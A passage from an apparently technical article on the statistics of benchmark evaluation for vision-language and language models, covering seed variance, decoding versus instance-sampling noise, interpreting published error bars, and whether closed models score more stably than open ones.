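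With the relative-depth scores, the formula predicts an average spread of 4.3 points for batches of 100, compared with 4.9 for semantic correspondence. For Llama 4 Scout, which scores 89.41%, it predicts 3.1 points. This is less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's expected spread on MME, even though Llama's task has markers and MME does not.

The advice to use more instances still holds, since matching the spread of 100 MME questions would take about 150 to 200 semantic-correspondence questions. But it also applies to any other task on which models score near 50%, and it would stop applying to a marked task once models did well on that task.

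Feng and colleagues' experiments on the markers themselves are better evidence of fragility. On the same instances, smaller marker labels cut Llama 4 Scout's semantic-correspondence score by 17.1 points and moved it from third place to sixth, so the choice of batch can't explain the change.

### What a few seeds reveal

Many evaluators can't run a large pool, so they try three or five seeds and report the standard deviation of the scores. This is a very imprecise measurement. If the scores follow a normal curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

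s√((k − 1)/b) to s√((k − 1)/a)

Here s is the observed standard deviation, k is the number of seeds, and a and b are the values that cut off the bottom and top 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The chi-square distribution describes sums of squared normal variables, and statistical software provides a and b. The table gives the ends of the interval as multiples of s.

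| Sampling seeds | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 to 1.05 |

If five seeds give a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. Using few seeds also often makes scores look more stable than they are. The measured spread is less than half the true spread 22% of the time with three seeds and 9% of the time with five.

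A single batch also gives an estimate of the spread. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, its standard error is 4.9 points. The Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 50% to 69%, and across that range the standard error only varies from 5.0 to 4.6 points. One batch therefore estimates the spread much more precisely than five scores do, because it uses 100 separate results rather than five. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent.

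Rankings are also hard to estimate from a few seeds. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), a text-only study, used five seeds to test whether the order of different prompts stays the same. With 50 examples per evaluation, the average rank correlation between seeds ranged from 0.456 to 0.763, depending on the model, and for Qwen the reported variation was ±0.310. These results show that 50 examples don't give a dependable order, but they can't establish precisely how unstable it is, because the ten possible pairs of seeds all reuse the same five runs.

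### Five batches of 200 or one of 1,000

Splitting 1,000 answers per model into five disjoint batches of 200 adds no information about the score or its spread. The average of five equally large batches is the score on all 1,000 instances, so it has the same standard error. For a model that scores 60%, one batch of 200 has a standard error of 3.46 points. Averaging five batches divides this by √5, which gives 1.55 points, the same as the formula gives for a single batch of 1,000.

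The split can make the result less precise if the evaluator discards the instance results and works only from the five scores. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier for the interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78. On average, the interval becomes a third wider, ±4.0 points instead of ±3.0, even though the models answered the same questions.

Five overlapping draws are even less efficient. If each takes 200 instances from a pool of 1,000, together they cover only about 670 different instances. An evaluator who reruns the model for every draw collects 1,000 answers, but about a third of them repeat instances from earlier draws.

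The text-only study *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) bootstrapped intervals for 210 checkpoints saved during model training. It also calculated the intervals by formula, because bootstrapping takes a lot of computation. With enough resamples, the two kinds of interval converged, much as they agreed on *VANTAGE-Bench*. For a plain accuracy score, drawing many resamples therefore adds little to what the formula already gives.

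Repeated draws are still useful for results whose spread has no simple formula. Rank is the main example, because it depends on all the models at once. Other examples are macro F1 and scores from a complicated sampling plan that draws whole videos from several categories. An evaluator can also use stored results to try smaller batches before the next round of testing and see at what size a particular pair of models starts to switch order in the ranking.

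Disjoint batches can reveal problems that a formula assumes are absent. Suppose an evaluator tests a closed-source model that scores about 60% on five batches of 200 instances, each on a different day. If only the choice of instances matters, the five scores should have a standard deviation of around 3.5 points, and it would exceed 5.3 by chance only about 5% of the time. A larger value is a reason to check whether the provider changed the model, whether questions from the same image ended up in the same batch, or whether the scoring code treated one batch differently.

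## Separating instance choice from decoding and training randomness

A stored answer records a single attempt, and a model that picks its tokens partly at random may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Batches drawn from stored answers therefore differ both in which questions they contain and in how chance affected each answer. To separate these effects, an evaluator needs more than one answer per question.

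### A formula for both sources

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering instance i correctly. Suppose the evaluator draws n instances from a very large pool, collects K independent answers to each and averages everything. The variance of the score is then

Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nK)

The first term comes from the choice of instances. Var(pᵢ) measures how much the chance of success differs from one instance to another, and averaging over n instances divides it by n. The second term comes from decoding. One answer to instance i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). E[…] is the average of this variance over the pool, and it is divided by nK because the score averages nK answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which studies text-only benchmarks, calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise, and their sum total noise.

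With K = 1, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average of the pᵢ. This is the accuracy formula from earlier, so the usual standard error already includes decoding randomness. Adding the standard deviation across reruns to it would count that randomness twice.

As an example, suppose a model always answers half of the instances correctly and has a 20% chance on each of the others. Its average accuracy is 60%. The pᵢ lie 0.4 above or below that average, so Var(pᵢ) = 0.16. The decoding term is 0 for the first half and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second, which averages 0.08. For 100 instances:

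| Answers per instance | Part from instances (points) | Part from decoding (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

(The parts combine as squares: 4.0² + 2.8² ≈ 4.9².)

Generating ten answers per instance instead of one, for a total of 1,000 answers, cuts the standard error by only 0.8 points. Generating one answer for each of 1,000 different instances would cut it to 1.5 points.

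Repeated answers are more useful when there are no more instances to draw. If those 100 instances are the whole pool and the evaluator only wants the score on that pool (what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy), the first term disappears. The standard error is then 2.8 points with one answer per instance and 0.9 with ten. Repeated answers can also help when comparing two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between instances cancels in the difference. In most such comparisons, Wang found that decoding contributed more than the choice of questions.

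The formula also shows why lowering the temperature doesn't make a score a more precise estimate for new questions. Suppose the model above became fully deterministic and still scored 60%. Every pᵢ would be 0 or 1, the decoding term would be zero and Var(pᵢ) would rise to 0.24. The standard error with one answer per instance would still be 4.9 points. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The choice of questions contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and decoding contributed more at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

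### Estimating the two parts

Two runs on the same instances are enough for a rough estimate of E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. The two answers to instance i differ in correctness with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the estimate is half the share of instances whose result changes between the runs. In the example above, about 16% of the results would change, which gives 0.08. Subtracting this from p(1 − p) = 0.24 leaves 0.16 as the variance due to the choice of instances.

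With more runs, the evaluator can calculate the variance of the K results on each instance, dividing by K − 1, and average these variances over the instances. Evaluators more often take the standard deviation of the K overall scores, but this discards most of the information. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a right answer. Estimates of the decoding variance based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual questions, so their typical error was about 22 times as large.

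### Reruns at temperature 0

*VANTAGE-Bench* ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature 0 on five of the eight tasks. The standard deviation across runs was 0.09 points on video questions, 0.31 on event verification, 0.32 on video captioning, 0.40 on tracking and 0.42 on spatial pointing. One video question is worth 0.08 points, so a typical rerun changed the video question score by about one question.

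Three runs give only a rough standard deviation. According to the table in the previous section, the true value could be 6.3 times the measured one, or about 2 points for event verification. Even that would be about half the standard error from the choice of instances, which is about 3.9 points for this model and task. The evaluators also turned off written reasoning, so the result may not carry over to models that reason at length before they answer.

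Benchmark scores can change even at temperature 0 because the exact arithmetic for a request depends on which other requests are in its batch. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different batch can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

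Rounding usually makes no difference, because one token is clearly ahead. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can decide which one ranks first. The model then builds on that token, so the rest of the answer may change too. A long chain of reasoning contains more near-ties and leaves more text for an early change to affect. With a closed-source model, the provider may also have changed a setting that the evaluator can't see.

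### Reruns with random decoding

*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* provides a much larger set of reruns. Each of eight models answered every question with three decoding seeds at its recommended temperature. The classification part has 9,161 images, each shown in two multiple-choice formats.

Depending on the model and format, only 44–84% of the multiple-choice questions got the same answer with all three seeds. Yet the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on the full set of these questions was never more than 1.12 points across seeds.

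The scores were stable because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Between the first two seeds, 380 to 1,018 results per model and format changed from right to wrong, and 371 to 975 changed from wrong to right. The changes were concentrated on questions the models found hard. Models were right 26–37% of the time on questions where their answer varied, compared with 41–68% where it did not.

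These counts allow a check with the two-run method. Between 8% and 22% of the results changed, so E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] is between about 0.04 and 0.11. With 9,161 images, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.35 points across reruns. The published standard deviations average 0.4 points in one format and 0.3 in the other. They should be slightly larger than predicted because the agricultural study weights every dataset equally, regardless of size. Since p(1 − p) is close to 0.25 for most of these models, decoding accounts for between a sixth and just under half of the variance of a single-answer score, and differences between images account for the rest.

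Equal weighting caused a much bigger problem on another part of the benchmark, where the models answered multiple-choice questions from seven existing visual question answering datasets. One of these, MIRAGE, contributed a single question, so answering it correctly added 100/7 = 14.3 points to the average over the seven datasets. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 50.4%, 52.0% and 65.4% with the three seeds. Without MIRAGE, it scored 58.8%, 60.7% and 59.7%. The evaluators dealt with this by pooling all the questions so that each counts equally. An average over categories has the same weakness if any category is very small, and readers can easily miss this when a paper reports only the total number of questions.

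### The unexplained figures in *VMMU*

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, tested five closed-source models on 210 questions, 30 from each of seven subjects. It ran each model five times and reports that the models' ranking did not change. The ranking also matched the one on the full set of 2,548 questions. The paper gives the average accuracy as 71.92 ± 3.52 but doesn't define the "±" where it describes the experiment. The 3.52 is the mean of the five models' own "±" figures, so it does not describe the uncertainty of the 71.92.

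Each model's figure seems to be the standard deviation of its five scores on the same 210 questions. The formula limits how large that should be, because the decoding term can't exceed p(1 − p)/n and reaches that maximum only if the model has the same chance of answering every question correctly.

| Model | Average accuracy | Published ± (points) | Upper limit from decoding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
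| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.43% | 1.73 | 2.12 |
| o3 | 79.62% | 4.03 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.70% | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.19% | 4.03 | 3.38 |
| Sonnet 4.0 | 54.67% | 4.16 | 3.44 |

Four of the five figures are above the limit. Any one of them could exceed it by chance, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise. But real exam questions vary a lot in difficulty, so the true decoding variance should be well below the maximum. If it were half the maximum, figures as large as these would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

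The figures therefore probably measure something else. They would make more sense if each run used a new draw of questions, or if Dang and colleagues calculated a standard deviation for each subject and averaged the seven. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so ±3.52 is not a reliable estimate, for planning a test, of either decoding randomness or the effect of choosing different questions.

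### Training seeds

The formula assumes that random variation in the score on one instance is independent of the variation on the others. Wang points out that this holds for decoding seeds but not for training seeds. Retraining changes the model's weights, which affect every answer. One training run might produce a model that is slightly worse at reading all charts, and adding more chart questions would not average that out. Training randomness therefore needs its own term, which shrinks only when the evaluator averages over more trained models.

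*Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) measured how much scores on 14 benchmarks vary between repeated training runs. SR trained LLaVA-1.5-7B five times with different seeds. For InternVL2.5, whose full training data is not public, SR repeated only the final fine-tuning stage, at four model sizes. SR then repeated the experiment with the same seed every time. The figures the paper calls "variance" are standard deviations.

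| Benchmark | Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, different seeds / same seed (points) | InternVL2.5-8B, different seeds / same seed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 14,233 | 0.32 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 1.25 |
| VizWiz | 4,000 | 1.38 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.75 |
| MM-Vet | 217 | 1.08 / 0.58 | 3.09 / 1.06 |
| V-Pos | 76 | 4.22 / 0.75 | not tested |

Fixing the training seed did not make training repeatable. On ScienceQA, scores varied more across runs with the same seed than across runs with different seeds. However, each figure is based on five runs, so most of the differences between the columns could be due to chance.

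Small benchmarks have some of the largest standard deviations, but that alone doesn't show that retraining affects them differently from larger ones. On V-Pos, which asks about the positions of objects, one question is worth 1.3 points. Independent changes in individual answers could produce a standard deviation of up to 5.7 points, more than the 4.22 that SR measured.

ScienceQA gives clearer evidence that training randomness changes many answers together. The 2B version of InternVL2.5 scored about 83% on it, so if each answer changed independently, the standard deviation would be at most 0.6 points. SR measured standard deviations of 1.44 points with different seeds and 1.88 with the same seed.

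Training randomness matters for a claim that a new training method is better, but not for a ranking of released models, because their weights are fixed. SR notes that papers often credit gains of 0.5 to 1 point to a change in architecture, and on several of these benchmarks retraining alone can produce a gain that large.

Variation across training seeds also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of instances. LLaVA's score on ScienceQA had a standard deviation of 0.28 points across training seeds, but its standard error for new questions of the same kind is about 0.7 points. Wang compared text models that differed only in their training seed and found no fixed relation between variation from the seed and variation from the choice of questions. On NQ, pairs of these models differed significantly more often than the choice of questions would explain, and on HellaSwag they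 differed less often than it would explain.

### Reading a published "plus or minus"

The meaning of a "±", like that of "seed", depends on what changed between the results. Reruns on the same instances vary only the decoding. Redrawing or resampling the instances measures the effect of instance choice together with decoding randomness, and retraining the model measures training randomness together with any decoding randomness. The meaning also depends on whether the figure is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval.

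When a paper leaves this out, a quick calculation can narrow the possibilities. For plain accuracy with one answer per instance, calculate b = √(p(1 − p)/n) and compare it with the published figure:

| Published ± | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Far below b | Reruns on the same instances |
| About b | Standard error from one batch, or standard deviation across redrawn batches |
| About 2b | 95% interval for the choice of instances |
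| Far above 2b | Resampling of larger groups, such as whole datasets, or retraining |

For Qwen3-VL-8B on the video questions in *VANTAGE-Bench*, b is 1.37 points. The published interval of ±2.68 is about twice b, and the rerun figure of 0.09 is far below b. In the agricultural study, Gemma-4-31B scored 54.9% in one of the multiple-choice formats, with a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. That interval is about five times b, which is only 0.5 points here, because the evaluators resampled the 220 datasets rather than the 9,161 images. The same model's standard deviation across decoding seeds was 0.18 points.

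The check is less reliable for scores with partial credit, which usually vary less than b suggests, and for batches that cover most of a limited pool. Training figures can fall anywhere in the table, as the ScienceQA results show.

A small benchmark can look very precise if an interval based on reruns is mistaken for one that covers the choice of instances. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on reruns alone. Evaluators can make such intervals as narrow as they like by adding reruns. In the example at the start of this section, 100 reruns would reduce the standard error from decoding to 0.3 points, but the standard error for new questions would still be 4.0 points.

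## Why closed-source and weaker models can both look stable

When an evaluator redraws a batch many times, the scores of very strong and very weak models may barely move, while those of models in the middle vary much more. Most of this difference comes from how high or low the scores are, not from whether a model is closed-source. Closed-source models, which are available only through their provider's service with the weights and some settings hidden, can look more consistent because many of the strongest models are closed.

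### The same spread at 10% and 90%

The standard error of an accuracy p depends on p(1 − p), so it is the same at 10% as at 90%. With 100 instances, it is 3.0 points at either accuracy, compared with 5.0 at 50%. When a model solves or fails nearly every question, its score varies only with how many of the few exceptions are in the sample.

| Accuracy | Spread for 100 instances (points) | Spread relative to the score | Spread relative to the error rate |
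|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 70% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.3 | 17% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 4.3 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 70% |

The weak model's score varies far more in relative terms. Someone could report a rise from 10% to 13% as a 30% improvement, even though a new batch of test instances alone can easily cause it. Claims about a strong model's errors have the same problem, because a rise from 90% to 93% can be reported as a 30% cut in errors.

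When a model's accuracy is near zero, a small batch can hide the variation completely. A model with a true accuracy of 2% gets every question wrong in 36% of batches of 50. Two scores of zero in a row would look perfectly stable, but the Wilson interval for 0 correct out of 50 extends up to 7%.

An open model can also look stable because its score is near the ceiling. In the robustness study by Saxena and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-VL-30B scored 90.7% on clean MMBench images. The expected spread for 100 such questions is 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 points for the closed model Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 86.33% on the Vietnamese exam questions of Dang and colleagues.

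### Models that guess or repeat one answer

Weak models are stable only if they score near zero, which they usually don't on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among four options gives a spread of 4.3 points on 100 questions, the same as for a model with 75% accuracy. Guessing between yes and no gives a spread of 5.0 points, the maximum for 100 questions.

In tests by Dang and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B scored 25.45% and Aya-Vision-8B 25.56%, close to the 25.92% expected from random guessing. With 100 questions, both models' scores would have a spread of about 4.4 points, a point more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

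A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% if half the right answers are "yes". Its spread depends on how the evaluator draws each batch of 100 questions. With simple random draws, the number of questions whose right answer is "yes" varies, so the score has a spread of 5.0 points. If every batch contains exactly 50 "yes" and 50 "no" questions, the model always scores 50% and has no spread. A model that guesses at random would still have a spread of 5.0 points on these balanced batches, so the model that always answers "yes" would look more stable, even though neither does better than chance.

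*VANTAGE-Bench* seems to contain a real case. These are some of its results on referring expressions, where the model locates a described object, and on event verification, where it says whether an event happened:

| Task | Model | Score | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring expressions | Gemma-4-E2B | 5.52 | ±0.40 |
| Referring expressions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.70 | ±1.41 |
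| Referring expressions | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.78 | ±0.87 |
| Event verification | Gemma-4-E2B | 27.65 | ±4.52 |
| Event verification | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.39 | ±7.64 |
| Event verification | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.00 | ±6.26 |

On both tasks, the weakest model has the narrowest interval and the model in the middle has the widest. On referring expressions, Gemma's interval is narrow because the model almost never finds the object.

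The event verification result has a different explanation, which is that Gemma probably answered "no" to almost every question. The task has 104 events that happened and 59 that did not, and it is scored by macro F1. A model that always answered "no" would score 26.6. A model that answered "yes" once, correctly, and "no" to the other 162 questions would score 27.65, exactly Gemma's score. Resampling those answers gives an interval of about ±4.5 points, which also matches Gemma's. Most of that interval probably comes from changes in the share of events that did not happen from one resample to the next. If every resample kept the 104-to-59 split, the interval would nearly vanish.

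The same model no longer looks stable on spatial pointing, which has four options. It scored 31.74 on this task, with an interval of ±2.94 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.90 with ±2.39.

### When the software can't read the answer

A model can also score near zero because the scoring software can't read its answer format. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the software fails to read 90% of its answers and counts them as wrong. The model scores about 8%, with a spread of 2.7 points for 100 questions. Fixing the software would raise the spread to 4.0 points, so the bug made the model look steadier.

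On object localization, where the model draws boxes around all objects of a given kind, Cosmos-Reason2-32B scored 4.35 and the smaller 8B version scored 83.88. *VANTAGE-Bench* attributes the 32B model's low score to a fault in the output format. The two models' intervals are almost identical, ±0.91 and ±0.89 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the intervals would see no sign of a problem.

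Some evaluators leave unreadable answers out of the average instead, so each model is scored on a different set of questions. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to identify the title, culture, period, origin and creator of 750 museum objects from photographs. Pixtral-12B gave no readable record for 74 objects, 36 of them from East Asia. Only a fifth of the collection came from that region, but it was where Pixtral did best. Dropping the failures therefore removes many of the objects Pixtral was most likely to get right.

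Jiang and colleagues' main accuracy figure counts an object as correct only if all five fields are right. Treating Pixtral's unreadable answers as wrong lowers its accuracy from 5.77% to 5.20%. When they did the same for every model, Pixtral and Qwen3-VL-Plus swapped places in the ranking.

### Low scores don't make a ranking stable

As scores approach zero, the gaps between models shrink faster than the random variation between batches does. Suppose two models score 60% and 40% on batches of 100 instances, and their errors are unrelated. The gap is 20 points with a standard deviation of 6.9, so the better model nearly always wins. On a much harder test, they might score 6% and 4%. The gap is then 2 points with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the weaker model will often tie or win. The same happens near 100%, with scores of 96% and 94%.

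*Pothen* is a test of this kind. On the full set of objects, the nine models got all five fields right in 2.13% to 7.87% of their readable answers. GPT-5.4-mini came first, with a 95% interval of 6.00% to 9.87%. This interval is narrower than the roughly ±3.6 points expected for a score of 50% on 750 objects, but the next three models' scores of 7.60%, 7.38% and 7.03% all fall well inside it.

Jiang and colleagues checked the ranking on a smaller set that people had also scored, with 50 to 75 complete records per model. People ranked GPT-4.1-mini first, accepting 4 of its 51 records (7.84%). The language model that judged the full benchmark accepted only 2 of those 51 and ranked Pixtral-12B first with 7.46%. The rank correlation between the two scorings was 0.283, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.912, so they might agree closely or be unrelated.

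Jiang and colleagues resampled the objects 20,000 times to see how the ranking changes when the objects change. That correlation doesn't measure this directly because it compares two ways of scoring. The leader under human scoring stayed first in 38.73% of the resamples and the judge's leader in 34.37%, even with ties counted as first place. The models' records came from different subsets of objects, so some of the differences between models reflect which objects they got.

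The ranking by average accuracy over single fields was more stable, even though these averages run from 36% to 50% on the full set, where a single right-or-wrong result has much larger variance. The leader under the judge's scores kept sole first place in 82.77% of resamples, and the leader under the human scores did so in 51.38%. With this measure, each object contributes up to five results, and partly correct records receive some credit.

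### Whether closed access adds stability

In two comparisons from *VANTAGE-Bench*, closed and open models with similar scores have equally wide intervals, which suggests that closed access does not itself make scores steadier. On video questions, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.46 and the open Qwen3-VL-32B scored 71.30, both with intervals of ±2.55 points. On spatial pointing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.04 and the open Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.74, both with intervals of ±2.79 points.

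These matches are almost inevitable because, under the accuracy formula, the score and the number of questions determine the spread of stored answers. The matches therefore provide no evidence about access.

Object localization is more informative, because models with similar scores can have very different intervals:

| Model | Access | Score | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 69.30 | ±0.72 |
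| Qwen3-VL-32B | open | 72.67 | ±2.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 77.21 | ±1.73 |
| Cosmos3-Edge | open | 79.02 | ±0.70 |

Whether a model is open or closed doesn't predict how steady it is. GPT-5.6 Sol is much steadier than Qwen3-VL-32B, but the open Cosmos3-Edge is steadier than the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. The images contain 43.6 boxes on average, so one likely reason for the differences is that some models spread their errors evenly over the images while others fail completely on a few.

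Averages over groups of models can still create the impression that it does. Applying the accuracy formula to the scores of Dang and colleagues gives these expected spreads for batches of 100:

- 4.1 points on average for the four closed models that reason at length before answering
- 4.8 points for the three closed models that do not
- 4.7 points for the ten open models

An evaluator who tested only the first and last groups might credit closed access with a difference that comes from higher scores.

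Closed access makes stability harder to measure. Providers may fix or hide the temperature and other decoding settings. For plain accuracy with one answer per question, this doesn't change the total spread across new batches of questions, but it can make reruns on the same questions look steadier. Some services also don't let users set the decoding seed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, ran two open models with three seeds each but GPT-5.2 with only one, because OpenAI's service did not support seeds. A study like this doesn't measure how much the closed model varies between runs, and readers can easily mistake the missing measurement for a lack of variation.

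Providers can also filter requests. In *Pothen*, the provider's safety filters blocked 38 or 39 outputs for each of the three Qwen models that Jiang and colleagues accessed through an online service. The two Qwen models with downloadable weights had no invalid outputs. If the provider changed its filters between two batches, the set of scored questions would change.

Silent updates are a bigger risk, because they can change the model itself. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 batches of 100 questions, and halfway through, an update raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 86%. The standard deviation of the 20 scores would be about 4.8 points, instead of the 3.8 expected if accuracy had stayed at 83% throughout. With only 20 batches, a difference that small could be due to chance. Comparing the first ten batches with the last ten would show the change much more clearly, since the six-point gap is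 about 3.6 times its standard error. Evaluators should record the date of each batch and use dated model versions where the provider offers them.

### Stability across sub-tasks

Some research finds closed models more stable, but it measures something else. *Evaluating and Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models in Perception Ability Lens* (Chen, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduces AbilityLens, a collection of about 12,000 instances from 11 existing benchmarks. It covers six perception abilities, such as counting and reading text, and each ability has several sub-tasks from different sources.

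Each model has a z-score on each sub-task, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of the 18 models tested. Its stability score for an ability is the standard deviation of its z-scores within that ability, and lower means steadier. A model that is one standard deviation above average on every counting test gets a perfect score of zero, even though it could gain or lose several points on each of those tests with a new draw of questions.

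Chen and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally steadier than open ones at similar accuracy. In their example, GPT-4o has an accuracy of 70.32 and a stability score of 37.52 (lower is steadier), while the open Qwen2-VL-72B has 71.92 and 44.56. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses a similar measure across 13 benchmarks and seven abilities, also reports a substantial gap.

The AbilityLens figures are less clear-cut than that conclusion. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a stability score of 38.71, where lower is better, slightly ahead of the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38.92. The closed GPT-4-vision has a published average of 64.20, although the six figures in its row average 74.20, and either value places it among the four least stable models. On counting, all three closed models score around 85, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 45.

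Sampling error may also account for part of the measured instability. Some sub-tasks have as few as 40 questions, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points for a model that scores 50%. A different sample of questions could change a model's z-scores even if its abilities were even across sub-tasks.

Other measures of stability conflict on whether closed models are more stable than open ones. *Promptception* (2025) varied the wording of the prompt on MMStar, a multimodal benchmark, and found that the closed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive than medium-to-large open models. *S-GRADES* (2026), a text-only study of essay grading, used three seeds to choose the example essays in the prompt. The standard deviation of agreement with the reference grades was 0.0047 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.0099 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.0111 for the open Llama 4 Scout. Neither experiment shows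 how much scores change when the test questions change.

### Dividing the observed spread by the expected spread

To compare the stability of models with different scores, an evaluator can divide each model's observed spread by the spread expected at its score:

ratio = observed standard deviation / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the model's average accuracy over the batches and n is the batch size. If the batches come from a limited pool, the expected spread also needs the correction for pool size.

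Suppose a closed model averages 90% over 20 batches of 100 test instances, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and an open model averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The open model's spread is 50% larger, but random sampling alone would produce standard deviations of about 3.0 points at 90% accuracy and 4.9 points at 60%. The observed spreads are 1.07 and 0.98 times those values, so there is no sign that the closed model is steadier.

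Ratios also vary by chance, especially with few batches. If the formula is right and the scores roughly follow a normal curve, 95% of ratios should fall in these ranges:

| Number of batches | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 to 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.68 to 1.31 |
| 100 | 0.86 to 1.14 |

A ratio above the range, like an unusually large spread across disjoint batches, is a reason to check for a changed model, shared images or a scoring fault. A ratio below the range can result from balancing the batches by label or from drawing overlapping batches without correcting for the pool size.

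Partial credit also lowers the ratio. On referring expressions in *VANTAGE-Bench*, the published intervals are 0.51 times as wide as the accuracy formula gives for Gemma-4-E2B, 0.59 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For tasks with partial credit, the evaluator should replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the recorded instance results.

Comparing models with similar accuracy is still best, because the ratio removes the effect of the score only if the formula's assumptions hold. If one model scores 90% and the other 60%, the evaluator can look for another task on which their scores are closer. Deleting questions that the stronger model got right would not work, because the evaluator would be choosing the questions by the results.

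Very little published data is suitable for this test. No multimodal experiment seems to report the spread across sampling seeds separately for closed and open models, along with the batch size and number of seeds. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 batches for four closed and five open models, but they report only the average standard deviation across all nine.

The closest results come from text-only benchmarks. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning with people's preferences, generated 1,440 new tasks with each of three seeds. The closed GPT-6-Astra scored 92.85%, 93.19% and 91.67%, and the open GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.71%, 83.96% and 83.96%. The closed model varied slightly more (a standard deviation of 0.80 points against 0.72), although the formula predicts less variation for its higher scores (0.69 against 0.98). The ratios of observed to predicted deviation are 1.15 and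 0.74, both well within the range for three batches. In one task of *MathDebugger* (2025), the standard deviations over three seeds were 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.2 for Qwen2.5-72B, so the open Qwen model fell between the two closed ones.

Separate figures for Feng and colleagues' nine models wouldn't answer the question either if the batches were drawn from stored answers, because the formula would then determine each model's spread in advance. A real test would need new answers for every batch. Detecting a spread 20% larger than expected would take around 100 batches per model, or 10,000 answers if each batch has 100.

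## Deciding whether one model beats another

To decide whether one model beats another, an evaluator needs to know how uncertain the gap between their scores is. That uncertainty depends both on each model's standard error and on how often the two models fail on the same instances.

Much current practice follows Miller, who recommends reporting standard errors, adjusting them for clustered questions, averaging several answers per question, comparing models question by question, and working out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Bowyer and colleagues later objected that the normal approximation behind this advice fails on small samples. Version 0.6 of the lmms-eval toolkit from Zhang and colleagues added confidence intervals, clustered standard errors and a paired test. Most papers still use none of these methods. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and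 Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Why both models should answer the same batch

If model A answers one random batch and model B answers another, B may score lower only because its batch was harder. If both answer the same batch, a hard draw lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. For the results on a single instance,

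Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

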